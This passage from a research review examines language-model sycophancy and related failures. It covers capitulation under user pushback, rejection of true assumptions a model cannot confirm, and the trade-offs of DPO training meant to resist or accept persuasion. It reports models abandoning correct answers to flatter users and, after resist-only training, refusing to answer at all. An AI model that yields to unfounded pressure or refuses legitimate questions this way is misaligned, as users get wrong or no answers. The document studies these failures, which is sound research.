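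They also estimated that about 13 of 100 real questions put to chatbots contained a false assumption, so the 10% in the example above is a reasonable guess. With faulty questions weighted at 13%, a plain request for an answer scored best overall, and a prompt telling the model to look for false assumptions before answering scored worst. This weighting treats missing a false assumption as no worse than wrongly challenging a sound question, and faulty questions may be more common in specialised fields such as medicine.

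To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave models the assumptions on their own and asked only whether each was true. These are the results for the largest model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, on Cancer-Myth and on Syn-QA2, a set of factual questions generated from the Wikidata database.

| Source of the assumptions | Set-up | False ones rejected | True ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | No outside evidence | 93% | 33% |
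| Cancer-Myth | No outside evidence, with reasoning | 98% | 22% |
| Cancer-Myth | Web search | 96% | 31% |
| Syn-QA2 | No outside evidence | 92% | 74% |
| Syn-QA2 | No outside evidence, with reasoning | 92% | 72% |
| Syn-QA2 | Web search | 94% | 76% |

Gemini 3 Flash rejected two thirds of the true assumptions about cancer, and reasoning made it reject more. A model that rejected every assumption would score 100% in the third column, so the high scores there are weak evidence of good judgement. A larger model may check facts better, but the study didn't include one.

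Wang and colleagues conclude that models tend to reject whatever they can't confirm. At turn 5, this tendency would lead a model to tell the user that the filters didn't work, which nobody has shown either. A model needs to be able to answer that the matter is still open, as well as true or false. After the correction at turn 8, it also needs to recognise that the assumption has gained some support.

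On the commitment account, the model would check the assumption against the record of what it has accepted, which requires much less knowledge of the world. For example, it could tell from the conversation alone that it never agreed that the filters worked. The benchmarks described here don't test this kind of check, which may be easier than checking facts about cancer if the model keeps an accurate record.

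*What Patients Really Ask* (Xiong, Jia and Wong, 2026) found that patients' questions were more likely to contain incorrect assumptions when the preceding questions did. A detector could reasonably challenge assumptions more readily after finding a false one, but a single wrong challenge would then make further wrong challenges more likely.

### What models understand about opposed goals

Noticing that a user has started pushing for a conclusion requires some understanding of what each move does for the speaker. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) tested this in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment: The Crooked Path to Innocence*, using cross-examinations from three American trials. Their collection has 3,325 question-and-answer pairs, mostly from the O. J. Simpson trial, and people labelled some of the pairs with the effect of the witness's answer.

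In one example, a lawyer cross-examining a flight attendant presses her about whether she falsified an incident report, and she replies that a colleague once "corrected" one. GPT-4o correctly identified the answer as evasive but assessed it as damaging to her case. The answer helps her, because it implies that she did nothing wrong, but only until someone catches her in a contradiction.

The researchers adapted a formula that Nicholas Asher and colleagues had designed for conversations in which a third party, such as a jury, decides who wins:

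value of an answer = (coherence + responsiveness) × consistency × credibility × winning potential

Coherence is 1 if the answer connects to the earlier conversation and −1 if it doesn't. Responsiveness uses the same two values for whether the answer connects to the question just asked. If the speaker contradicts an earlier commitment, consistency is 0, and so is the whole value. Credibility runs from 0 to 1, and winning potential reflects whether the speaker could still win after the answer.

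Zheng and colleagues object that the formula can't distinguish an answer that helps the speaker's side from one that harms it if both are honest and relevant. In one trial, an expert witness for the defence argued that the police had coerced a confession. He admitted hearing no officer shout on the tapes, which helped the prosecution, but also testified that the officers' questions had told the defendant what to say, which helped the defence. The formula would give both answers the same value. The researchers therefore labelled whether each commitment helps or harms the speaker's side, and estimated credibility from visible signs such as whether the answer was relevant and clear.

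Larger models agreed with the human labels more often, especially about what a speaker had gained. Models with step-by-step reasoning often did worse than those without, especially about what a speaker had lost. They tended to mistake a witness's attempt to limit the damage for the effect of the whole answer. Zheng and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary, and they used the models without training them for the task.

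The results are only indirectly relevant to changes of goal. In a trial, everyone knows from the start which side each lawyer is on, so a model never has to notice that an investigation has become a contest. The test is more relevant to what happens after a shift. At turn 5, a remark about shut windows sounds harmless, but it concedes to the user that the filters worked. A model that misjudges how much a concession helps the other side will probably make too many.

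The researchers also found that the labelled features differed between cross-examination and direct examination, in which lawyers question their own witnesses. The content of people's moves therefore gives some indication of whether their goals are opposed.

### The missing data on shifts

Searches of the published literature found no conversations labelled with dialogue types, illicit shifts or moved goalposts. The nearest match was *DeliData* (2021), a collection of group discussions in which people solve a problem together. Its labels mark what each remark does within the deliberation, such as prompting others to discuss their solutions, offering a solution, agreeing or disagreeing. Every conversation in it is a deliberation, so a model couldn't learn from these labels to recognise when a deliberation turns into another type of dialogue.

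Tests based on formal theories of dialogue have the same gap. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* covers commitments and retractions, but only within persuasion. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), a survey of chatbots that use theories of argument, mentions control layers with "control dialogues", in which the parties decide what kind of dialogue to have next. Declared shifts, such as "Let's stop investigating and write the advert", could be usefully labelled as control dialogue.

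### Keeping a running probability of the dialogue type

People are often unsure what kind of conversation they are in. *Different Games in Dialogue* (Abulmiti, 2023) repeats an example in which an interviewer asks whether the interviewee has seen a certain film. The interviewee asks whether this is an informal chat or a formal interview, and the interviewer says it's a bit of both.

Abulmiti proposes that each speaker keeps a probability for the current type of conversation and updates it by Bayes' theorem after each move. The speaker also uses this probability to choose a reply. A reply gains points for fitting the type of conversation and loses points for clashing with it, in proportion to the speaker's confidence in that type. For example, a baker's reply of "get out, you're not wearing a mask" clashes badly with selling bread. With the weights in Abulmiti's example, the reply loses 0.78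 points if the baker is 98% sure that this is a sale, but would lose only 0.40 if the baker were 50% sure. The numbers are invented, and Abulmiti hasn't tested the method on real conversations.

A detector could use the same idea to judge whether a user has moved from inquiry to persuasion. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds of persuasion afterwards = odds beforehand × P(move given persuasion) / P(move given no persuasion)

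Suppose a detector starts with a 10% probability of persuasion, or odds of 1 to 9. The user then cites only the figures that favour the filters, dismisses the other office without giving a reason, and asks how to make the conclusion sound stronger. Assume that each move is three times as likely in persuasion as otherwise, and that the moves are independent once the type is known.

| Moves so far | Odds of persuasion | Probability of persuasion |
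|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |

Together, the moves make persuasion the likelier explanation, even though each is weak evidence on its own. A running probability combines this evidence across messages, which is its main advantage over a detector that judges each message separately.

Treating the moves as independent overstates the evidence. Someone who has dismissed the other office will naturally cite only the remaining figures, so the later moves add less than the first. If the second move were 1.5 times as likely under persuasion given the first, and the third 1.2 times as likely given both, the probability of persuasion would reach 38% instead of 75%. Xiong and colleagues also find that false assumptions cluster, which is another reason to doubt that moves in the same conversation are independent.

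The calculation also treats the type of dialogue as fixed, which makes it slow to detect a shift. Suppose the user makes ten moves that are each three times likelier in an inquiry. The probability of persuasion falls from 10% to less than 1 in 500,000, and the user would have to make ten persuasive moves to bring it back to 10%. A detector can avoid this by allowing for a change at every turn. With a 5% chance per turn that the user switches to persuasion, three persuasive moves after a long inquiry raise the probability to about 75%.

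### Why persuasion isn't proof of an illicit shift

Even a correct estimate of 75% means only that the user is probably trying to persuade someone. The conversation may have been a persuasion dialogue from the start, or the parties may have agreed to change goals, as at turn 7. The persuasion may also serve the inquiry, as when mathematicians test a proof in Aberdein's example.

An honest advocate who has announced a change of purpose selects favourable figures and looks for stronger wording, just as someone making an illicit shift does. If these moves are equally common in both cases, seeing more of them doesn't change the odds between the two. A detector could therefore put the probability of persuasion at 99% without helping to establish whether anything was wrong.

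To separate the two, the model needs the last two steps of Walton's procedure, which concern consent and the original goal. The conversation contains some of the evidence for these, and the model can ask about the rest. At 75%, asking the user "Is this report still meant to be neutral?" seems about right, because an honest user can answer it in a word and it isn't an accusation.

### What a proper test would need

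A test for illicit shifts needs whole conversations, with labels for each turn. The table shows some possible labels for three turns of the air-filter conversation.

| Label | Turn 4: proof that the filters did nothing | Turn 6: favourable findings in a "neutral" report | Turn 7: separate sales text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dialogue | Still presented as inquiry | Persuasion presented as inquiry | Persuasion |
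| Who knows of the change | Nobody has declared one | The model, but not the readers | The model and the readers |
| Standard of proof | Replaced without a reason | Unchanged, but the agreed comparison disappears from the report | Unchanged for the inquiry |
| Effect on the inquiry | Blocks it | Blocks it | None |
| Verdict | Moved goalposts | Illicit shift | Declared, legitimate shift |
| Good reply | Repeat "no effect shown" and say what data would help | Ask about the report's purpose and keep the comparison | Write the text without false claims |

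The labels should also record each party's commitments and, for every question, what it presupposes and whether the other party has accepted that presupposition. Annotators need to be able to mark two dialogue types at once, because a speaker can use the same question to seek information and to argue for a position. Where experts disagree about whether a shift was legitimate, the test should accept more than one answer, as the fallacy benchmark MAFALDA does.

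Legitimate changes should make up a large part of the collection. They should include declared shifts such as turn 7, persuasion that serves an inquiry, changes to the standard of proof that are open and well justified, and corrected figures such as the one at turn 8. Otherwise, a model could score well by objecting to every change, just as a model can score well on questions with false assumptions by rejecting every question.

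The pairs suggested earlier, with the same final message after different histories, would also be useful here. In both conversations, the final message asks for favourable findings only. In one, the user has already agreed that the report would be neutral. In the other, both parties have agreed from the start to write an advert and label it as one.

The test should score recognition and response separately, since a model that identifies turn 6 as an illicit shift may still write the slanted report. Recording how many turns a model takes to notice a shift would also help, because an objection at turn 6 can prevent a misleading report that could otherwise only be corrected after it had gone out.

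If illicit shifts are rare, a useful detector needs a very low false-positive rate, and establishing one also takes many legitimate conversations. A detector that raises no false alarms in 30 legitimate conversations could still have a true false-positive rate of about 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes roughly 300 legitimate conversations with no false alarms. Showing the same for declared shifts, which are probably the easiest to mistake for illicit ones, would take about 300 examples of declared shifts alone.

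## Whether resisting bad arguments makes models reject good ones

A model trained never to change an answer would ignore the corrected figure at turn 8 of the air-filter conversation. Training against persuasion can also lower a model's initial accuracy, which doesn't show up in a count of changed answers. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B only to resist persuasion. When a user asked whether it was sure, the original model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 73% to 40%, while the trained model's accuracy barely changed. But the trained model got only 44% right before the user questioned it, partly because some versions had learned to refuse to answer.

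### When pushback helps on balance

To judge whether a model responds well to objections, we need to measure both how often it capitulates when its answer was right and how often it makes a justified revision when its answer was wrong.

Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of those that the model abandons after an objection, and c the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Objections then turn a × k of all answers from right to wrong and (1 − a) × c from wrong to right, so:

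change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Pushback helps only if the first product is larger than the second, which means a must be below c / (c + k). Lee (2026) calls this threshold the break-even accuracy in *Room to Reconsider*.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions right. When someone objects to every answer, it abandons 10% of its right answers and fixes 30% of its wrong ones. It loses 8 right answers and gains 6, so its accuracy falls to 78%. At these rates, objecting to every answer raises accuracy only if the model starts below 75%.

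Now suppose training cuts both rates to 5%. The model changes 5 answers instead of 14, and its capitulation rate halves. But it loses 4 right answers and gains only 1, so the net loss grows to three points.

The formula also shows that capitulation matters more as models improve. At the original rates of 10% and 30%, a model that starts at 95% would lose about 8 points. But users probably object more often when the model is wrong, in which case *a* should be the share of right answers among those that users challenge. If users challenge wrong answers three times as often as right ones, that share falls from 80% to 57%, and the original rates produce a gain of about 7 points. The experiments below all set this share in advance, so they can't show how often real users' objections help.

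### DuET-PD

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured both kinds of change with a test called DuET-PD. It has 1,300 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects and 946 on safety topics such as misinformation and toxic content. Half of the questions were for training and half for testing.

Each model received three messages arguing for a wrong answer if it had answered correctly, or for the right answer if it had not. Some messages just repeated the answer, while others added an appeal to evidence, logic, authority or emotion. After each message, the researchers asked the question again but kept this check out of the conversation.

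On the knowledge questions, nine models, all now old, abandoned an average of 79% of their right answers and corrected 93% of their wrong ones. On safety, they abandoned 52% and corrected 54%. GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its right answers on knowledge and only 12% on safety, but it also accepted only 26% of the corrections on safety. Its headline accuracy of 27% under misleading persuasion exaggerates the effect of the persuasion, because it counts the knowledge questions that GPT-4o had got wrong before anyone argued with it.

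Tan and colleagues then compared three remedies on Llama 3.1 8B. The first was a prompt to consider evidence carefully, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by incorrect information. The second was resist-only training, which used DPO to favour replies that refuted misleading messages. The third, Holistic DPO, added examples in which the model accepted corrective messages. The table's last column applies the formula above to Tan and colleagues' results.

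| Questions | Remedy | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 37% | 97% | 99% | 63% |
| Knowledge | Prompt | 37% | 95% | 99% | 64% |
| Knowledge | Resist-only | 36% | 7% | 14% | 43% |
| Knowledge | Holistic DPO | 38% | 74% | 89% | 66% |
| Safety | None | 72% | 94% | 72% | 24% |
| Safety | Prompt | 72% | 81% | 87% | 38% |
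| Safety | Resist-only | 90% | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| Safety | Holistic DPO | 89% | 14% | 70% | 84% |

Holistic DPO narrowly did best on the knowledge questions. Llama was wrong so often that most of the persuasion argued for the right answer, and a model that always adopted the user's answer would have reached about 63% accuracy. Even after holistic DPO, Llama gave up three quarters of its right answers.

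Resist-only training does better on the safety questions, even though it left the model almost unable to accept a correction. The model had few errors to correct, since 90% of its answers were right at first. Tan and colleagues nevertheless recommend Holistic DPO for safety-critical uses. That makes sense if users mainly challenge wrong answers, because at these rates Holistic DPO would do better than resist-only training once fewer than about 84% of the challenged answers were right. It also makes sense if the remaining errors are serious enough that someone must be able to correct them.

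### Earlier balanced training

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had already trained models on both kinds of persuasion. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, instructed to argue in different ways and respond either receptively or stubbornly. At each turn, the program tried several replies and continued the conversation from each. A reply's score was the number of right answers in it and in everything that followed. For DPO, the higher-scoring of two alternative replies was preferred, so training could favour a bare "I disagree" if it led to the right answer later. Examples of resistance were more common, so the researchers removed some to balance the two kinds.

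The models were tested on conversations in which half of the persuasion was misleading and half was corrective. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training improved both abilities. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what made a trained 8B model switch answers. The probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one were alone enough to predict its decision 96% of the time. How confident the speakers sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to choose the more plausible answer, which works for trivia because a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. That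 strategy wouldn't help much at turn 8, where the model can't know from its training whether an office had 190 sick days or 140.

Both experiments also judge persuasion by whether the model ends up with the right answer. In DuET-PD, a model that changes its answer when a user merely repeats the right one gets credit for accepting a correction, even though the change isn't justified because the user has given no reason for it. Appeals to evidence changed 8 to 9 percentage points more of GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's answers than repetition did, but the increase was about the same whether the evidence supported a right answer or a wrong one.

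### Whether training can separate pressure from evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, August 2026) tested more directly whether models respond differently to pressure and to reasons. If a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if it was sure. If it had answered wrongly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer. The study used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and mathematics.

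Before any extra training, the models abandoned between 17% and 74% of their right answers under pressure, and corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones after reading the note. When the user presented the same note as their own opinion, the models corrected only 40% to 56%. Some caution about the source may be sensible, but a model that discounts a good reason because a user gave it will often fail to revise its answer when it should.

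The researchers then used DPO to train each model to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. Training to resist pressure reduced capitulation in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 it also made the model worse at using evidence. Some of these losses were small, such as a 3-point drop that appeared with only one version of the note. The largest was on fact-checking, where Llama 3.1 8B capitulated 33 points less often but also made 54 points fewer corrections from the reference note. Training the same model to accept evidence in mathematics raised corrections by 15 points, but also raised capitulation by 12.

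Training on both goals together reduced capitulation and improved the use of at least one version of the note in 10 of the 16 combinations. It worked worst on Qwen3 8B, which had seldom capitulated before training. Training this model only to resist pressure made it capitulate more on all four sets of questions, similar to how DPO made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic in Irpan and colleagues' experiment.

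To look for a cause inside the models, Ma and colleagues used the misconception questions to identify the 50 neurons (small computing units) that contributed most to yielding to pressure and the 50 that contributed most to learning from evidence. Between 32 and 45 neurons were in both sets. If the two behaviours depend on the same parts of a model, training that weakens one may well weaken the other.

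Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem with consistency training, which reduced the influence of right and wrong suggestions about equally. They then trained one version on answers that depended on whether the suggestion was correct. This mostly weakened the effect of consistency training, so the model followed more suggestions, both right and wrong. But the suggestions contained no evidence, so it is less clear that a model should have followed even the right ones.

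In these studies, training a model only to resist tended to make it worse at accepting corrections. Their apparent disagreement about how well balanced training solves this problem comes partly from how they count. Holistic DPO, for example, lowered the model's correction rate for wrong knowledge answers from 99% to 89%, which Ma and colleagues would count as a trade-off. The results also look more alike for Llama 3.1 8B, the one model that all three balanced-training experiments used. For that model, joint training achieved both of Ma and colleagues' goals on three of four question sets, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' method more than doubled the share of right answers the model kept without reducing its corrections. Balanced training therefore looks worthwhile, but a developer would have to test it on each new model.

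None of these studies shows that a model can reject bad evidence while accepting good evidence. Ma and colleagues' notes always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would have scored perfectly on corrections, even though it would also accept an invented study.

### Room to reason

Lee's November 2026 study suggests that some of the apparent conflict comes from cutting models off too early. It tested four small models on multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply, usually limited to either 96 tokens (about 70 words) or 1,024 tokens, before giving its final answer.

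| Model and questions | Reply limit in tokens | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, general | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, general | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, general | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
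| Qwen3 4B, science | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, science | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, science | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

With more room, the Qwen models corrected far more of their mistakes, and pushback went from harmless or slightly harmful to clearly helpful. They didn't become much better at keeping right answers, and Qwen3 4B abandoned more of them on the general questions. OLMo 2 started just above its break-even accuracy of 74.2% on the science questions, and its accuracy then fell, although the drop is within the margin of error.

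The user in this experiment never gave a reason, so these corrections aren't justified revisions either. The models found their own mistakes when prompted to look again. Doing so is a good response to "are you sure?", but a test that allows only a short reply will mostly miss it.

Lee also challenges the idea that capitulation and correction share a mechanism. He trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict when they would correct a wrong answer, then used it to predict when they would abandon a right one. The classifier improved predictions when replies were short, but with full replies it added nothing to what the model's initial confidence predicted. Ma and colleagues' internal analysis measured how strongly a model leaned towards one of two fixed answers, so it may have missed a difference between capitulation and correction that appears only after a model has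 reasoned at length.

Even so, the trade-off might persist in models that reason. Lee cut Qwen3 4B's capitulation rate from 6.1% to zero by altering the model's internal activity, but corrections fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. He ran that test without letting the model reason. Testing whether reasoning removes the trade-off would require repeating Ma and colleagues' training with long replies, and with larger models than either study used. Reasoning is also an incomplete defence. Even with long replies, Qwen3 4B abandoned 11% of the right answers in which it had at least 90% confidence.

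### Whether recognising a bad argument protects the answer

A model that could identify why an argument was bad might avoid this trade-off by rejecting the bad arguments and accepting the rest. But this works only if recognising a fault affects what the model does next.

In an early test, LOGICOM, adding fallacies to arguments made them more persuasive to models. Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023), in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, had GPT-3.5 argue for 200 controversial claims, such as that declawing cats should be illegal. GPT-3.5 convinced GPT-4 of 37% of the claims with ordinary reasoning, and of 67% when a helper model added fallacies. With GPT-3.5 as the opponent, the figures were 29% and 37%. The paper's headline figures for how much fallacies increased the chance of being convinced are 41% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for GPT-4, but these rates imply increases of 28%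 and 81%.

The claims had no agreed right answer, so a model that was convinced hadn't necessarily made a mistake. The helper could also use false information, which may have persuaded the models more than the faulty reasoning did. Still, Payandeh and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 accepted fallacies that another copy of GPT-3.5 had written on purpose. Evidently, the model could write fallacies on request but didn't always recognise them in an opponent's argument.

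Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, used factual questions to solve the problem of missing answers. They excluded any question that a model got wrong at first, or on which it accepted the false claim without an argument. They then gave the model up to three arguments containing the same type of fallacy. Llama 3.1 405B avoided the wrong answer 77% of the time on average, but only 29% when the arguments used a word in two different senses.

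Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most types of fallacy by 7 to 13 points on one set of questions. It didn't help with appeals to authority, which GPT-4 had resisted only 39% of the time. This may be because Shen and colleagues also used invented facts in their arguments. A model can often find a gap in reasoning by thinking longer, but it can't check whether an expert really made a statement that way.

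Plausible mistakes may mislead models more than blatant fallacies do. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a test in which users suggested wrong answers. Performance fell by 11% when the suggestion had no justification, by 7% when the justification was deliberately fallacious, and by 34% when it was a plausible mistake that a model had made by itself. Training on textbook fallacies could therefore leave a model vulnerable to the arguments most likely to mislead it.

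The clearest evidence of a gap between recognition and action comes from *CausalT5k* (2026), which tested five models on 1,000 cases containing a flaw in causal reasoning. The models identified the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they identified it and then gave an answer that ignored it. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, identified the flaw in 91% of cases, but it both identified the flaw and answered appropriately in only 42%. Such a model might point out that the office without filters improved too, and still conclude that the filters worked.

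### Training models to identify persuasive tactics

Huang, Kwak and An came closest to testing whether teaching models to recognise persuasion helps them resist it, in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (January 2026). Six models answered yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then received up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. The researchers checked each model's answer separately after every message, because a model may reject an argument in words and still change its answer.

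The first intervention was to ask the models to state how confident they were. This lowered average resistance to persuasion in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, whereas people who reflect on their certainty often become harder to persuade. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by 19 points on average, while Mistral 7B and the smallest Llama model mostly became more resistant. Thinking about confidence is evidently different from checking an argument, and a developer can't assume that it helps.

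The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 400 examples in which persuasion had succeeded, teaching it to resist by identifying the rhetorical tactics. They compared this with simply instructing the model to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the messages.

| Model | No help | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
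|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning beat the instruction by 4 to 7 points on three models, matched it on one and did much worse than it on the two Llama models. This only weakly supports teaching models to identify tactics, since an instruction that named no tactic achieved most of the benefit. The fine-tuning methods also differed. GPT-4o mini was fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, while the other models were fine-tuned by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

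The instruction's success should also be interpreted cautiously, because similar prompts did little in other studies. Tan and colleagues' prompt hardly changed Llama's answers to knowledge questions, and Lee found no measurable effect from telling Qwen3 4B not to change its answer without a reason. These studies used different models and different tests. Huang and colleagues used only misleading messages, so an instruction to hold firm could only help. They didn't test whether the instructed or fine-tuned models would still accept a good argument.

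*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested five persuasion tactics on models in simulated emergency-care consultations. The tactics succeeded between 35% and 39% of the time, with no significant differences between them. If some had worked far more often than others, teaching models to recognise those tactics would be an obvious remedy. The similar rates fit the idea that resistance is a general trait, which would favour training against pressure as a whole. But the averages can't rule out that models give way to different tactics for different reasons.

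No published study appears to compare training in recognising fallacies with training against sycophancy on the same models. Huang and colleagues' experiment would have come much closer to this comparison with a third group of models, trained on the same conversations to keep their answers without identifying any tactics. If the models that identified tactics resisted bad arguments no better than this group but accepted more good ones, recognition would still be worth teaching.

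## Whether models can judge the quality of an argument

Comparing recognition training with training against sycophancy requires deciding which arguments should have changed the model's answer. A developer who needs thousands of such decisions will usually get another model to make them. This grader may label training examples in advance or score the model's replies during training. Either way, the model being trained also learns the grader's mistakes.

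Whether models can judge the quality of an argument matters for every approach, because each one needs a judgement of how good a reason is. Random grading mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but a grader that always favours the same kind of bad argument will teach the model to favour it too.

### Strength, reasonableness and persuasive effect

People mean different things when they call an argument good. *Are LLMs Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, 2024) uses three criteria that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues proposed in 2017. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. It is reasonable if it helps to settle the issue for the people discussing it, which includes dealing with likely counterarguments. It is effective if it persuades its audience, which depends partly on clarity, arrangement,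 emotional appeal and the speaker's credibility.

After the correction at turn 8 of the air-filter conversation, the user could argue that the filters probably helped because sick days fell by 60 with them and by 12 without. That argument is fairly cogent. If a colleague had already pointed out that the office with filters also began to allow home working that year, the premises would still be true, but the argument would do little to settle the question unless it addressed home working. A story about an employee whose cough disappeared might persuade more readers than either version of the argument, although it is much weaker evidence.

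A developer who asks a grader to score "quality" could get a score for any of these. Bad arguments are dangerous to a model that has to withstand them when they persuade more than they should, so a grader that rewards persuasive effect would train the model in the wrong direction.

### Models as judges of 51 debates

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2026) examines whether models that argue well can also judge arguments. De Wynter and Yuan collected 51 debates. In 28 of them, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to follow a formal dialogue model called DE. In another 10, a person debated ChatGPT without those rules, and in the other 13, two models that both followed DE debated each other.

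DE was designed for educational debates. Its moves resemble those of Prakken's system, but a player can also demand that the other resolve a contradiction. At first the rules made GPT-4 Turbo challenge nearly every statement, so the researchers limited its questions and told it when to concede. Before each reply, the model wrote down the other player's apparent position and strategy, then its own. People conceded in 10 of the 28 debates against this version and in 1 of the 10 against ChatGPT, though these numbers are too small to show that the rules caused the difference.

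Five professional annotators then extracted the arguments from each debate and scored them on criteria such as whether an argument had reasons, whether those reasons were consistent and relevant, and how convincing the argument was. They also named a winner. They didn't know that some debaters were models. Their average agreement was 0.86 on the argument criteria but only 0.41 on the winner.

These figures are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

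kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the annotators give 80% of arguments the top score. A judge that gives every argument the top score will agree with them 80% of the time. Chance agreement is also 80%, so the judge's kappa is 0.

GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 repeated the annotators' task. Some matched the annotators' label up to 81% of the time on a single criterion, but kappa ranged from 0 to 0.6, and no model averaged more than about 0.3. GPT-4o did best, reaching 0.6 on whether the reasons were consistent and relevant. Searching automatically for a better prompt hardly helped.

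The model judges also chose winners that didn't match their own scores. The annotators' winner was the debater with the higher total score in 73% of cases. The figure was 71% for Phi-3.5 and 67% for GPT-4o with the optimised prompt, but only 37% for o3-mini and 35% for DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o with its ordinary prompt fell in between. The models seldom declared a draw, whereas the annotators did so in 24% of debates.

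On average, the models picked the second debater 62% of the time, compared with 37% for the annotators. The second debater was also a model, so the models judging the debate may have preferred either writing by models or whoever spoke second. The researchers would have had to swap the debaters' positions to tell these explanations apart.

### From poor agreement to lack of understanding

In their 2025 preprint, de Wynter and Yuan concluded that the models "do not understand the dialogue". The published abstract makes the more careful claim that the models were unable to show comprehension. Even that goes a little beyond the evidence, because a model acting as a judge can disagree with annotators for reasons other than a lack of comprehension.

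A judge could rank every argument correctly and still have a poor kappa if it scored each one a step too low. The judges also had to extract the arguments before scoring them, so disagreement about where an argument begins could look like disagreement about its quality. Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 often did not follow the required answer format, which may have added further errors.

Choosing a winner that doesn't match the total scores isn't necessarily a mistake. Adding up scores favours whoever makes more arguments, but a debater can win with one argument that the other side never answers. Matching the totals is also weak evidence of understanding, since Phi-3.5's winners matched its totals almost as consistently as the annotators' did, yet its kappa was 0 on three of the criteria. The annotators also agreed poorly about who had won, which doesn't mean that they failed to understand the debates.

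De Wynter and Yuan have a better case on the simplest criterion, whether an argument had any supporting reasons. The annotators usually saw reasons where the models often reported none or denied that there was an argument at all, and a stricter scale can't easily explain that difference.

They also treat arguing well as the easier ability, but *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) finds the opposite in a related area. It tested whether models could judge if a remark was appropriate in its context and whether they could produce appropriate remarks themselves, and many were substantially better at judging. So whether a model is better at producing language or judging it can depend on the task, and failing one task doesn't prove a general lack of understanding.

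Good agreement with human scores wouldn't prove that a model understands arguments either. Chen, Yu and Flek (2026), in *A Three-Level Audit of LLM Alignment for Argument Quality Assessment*, point out that most studies compare only the scores of models and people and never examine the reasoning behind them. A developer choosing a grader doesn't have to settle whether it understands arguments, because a judge with a kappa of 0.3 is a poor source of labels whatever the cause of the disagreement.

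### Newer models and expert ratings

All four of de Wynter and Yuan's judges are now old, and newer models do better on at least one demanding test. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains short texts that defend a position on a subject such as ethics, decision theory or AI safety, along with critiques of them. Experts can often agree on whether a particular objection to utilitarianism works, even though nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true. Whether an objection works also depends on the text it responds to. An objection about infinite amounts of happiness is sensible if the text doesn't address the problem, but nearly irrelevant if the text is limited to finite cases.

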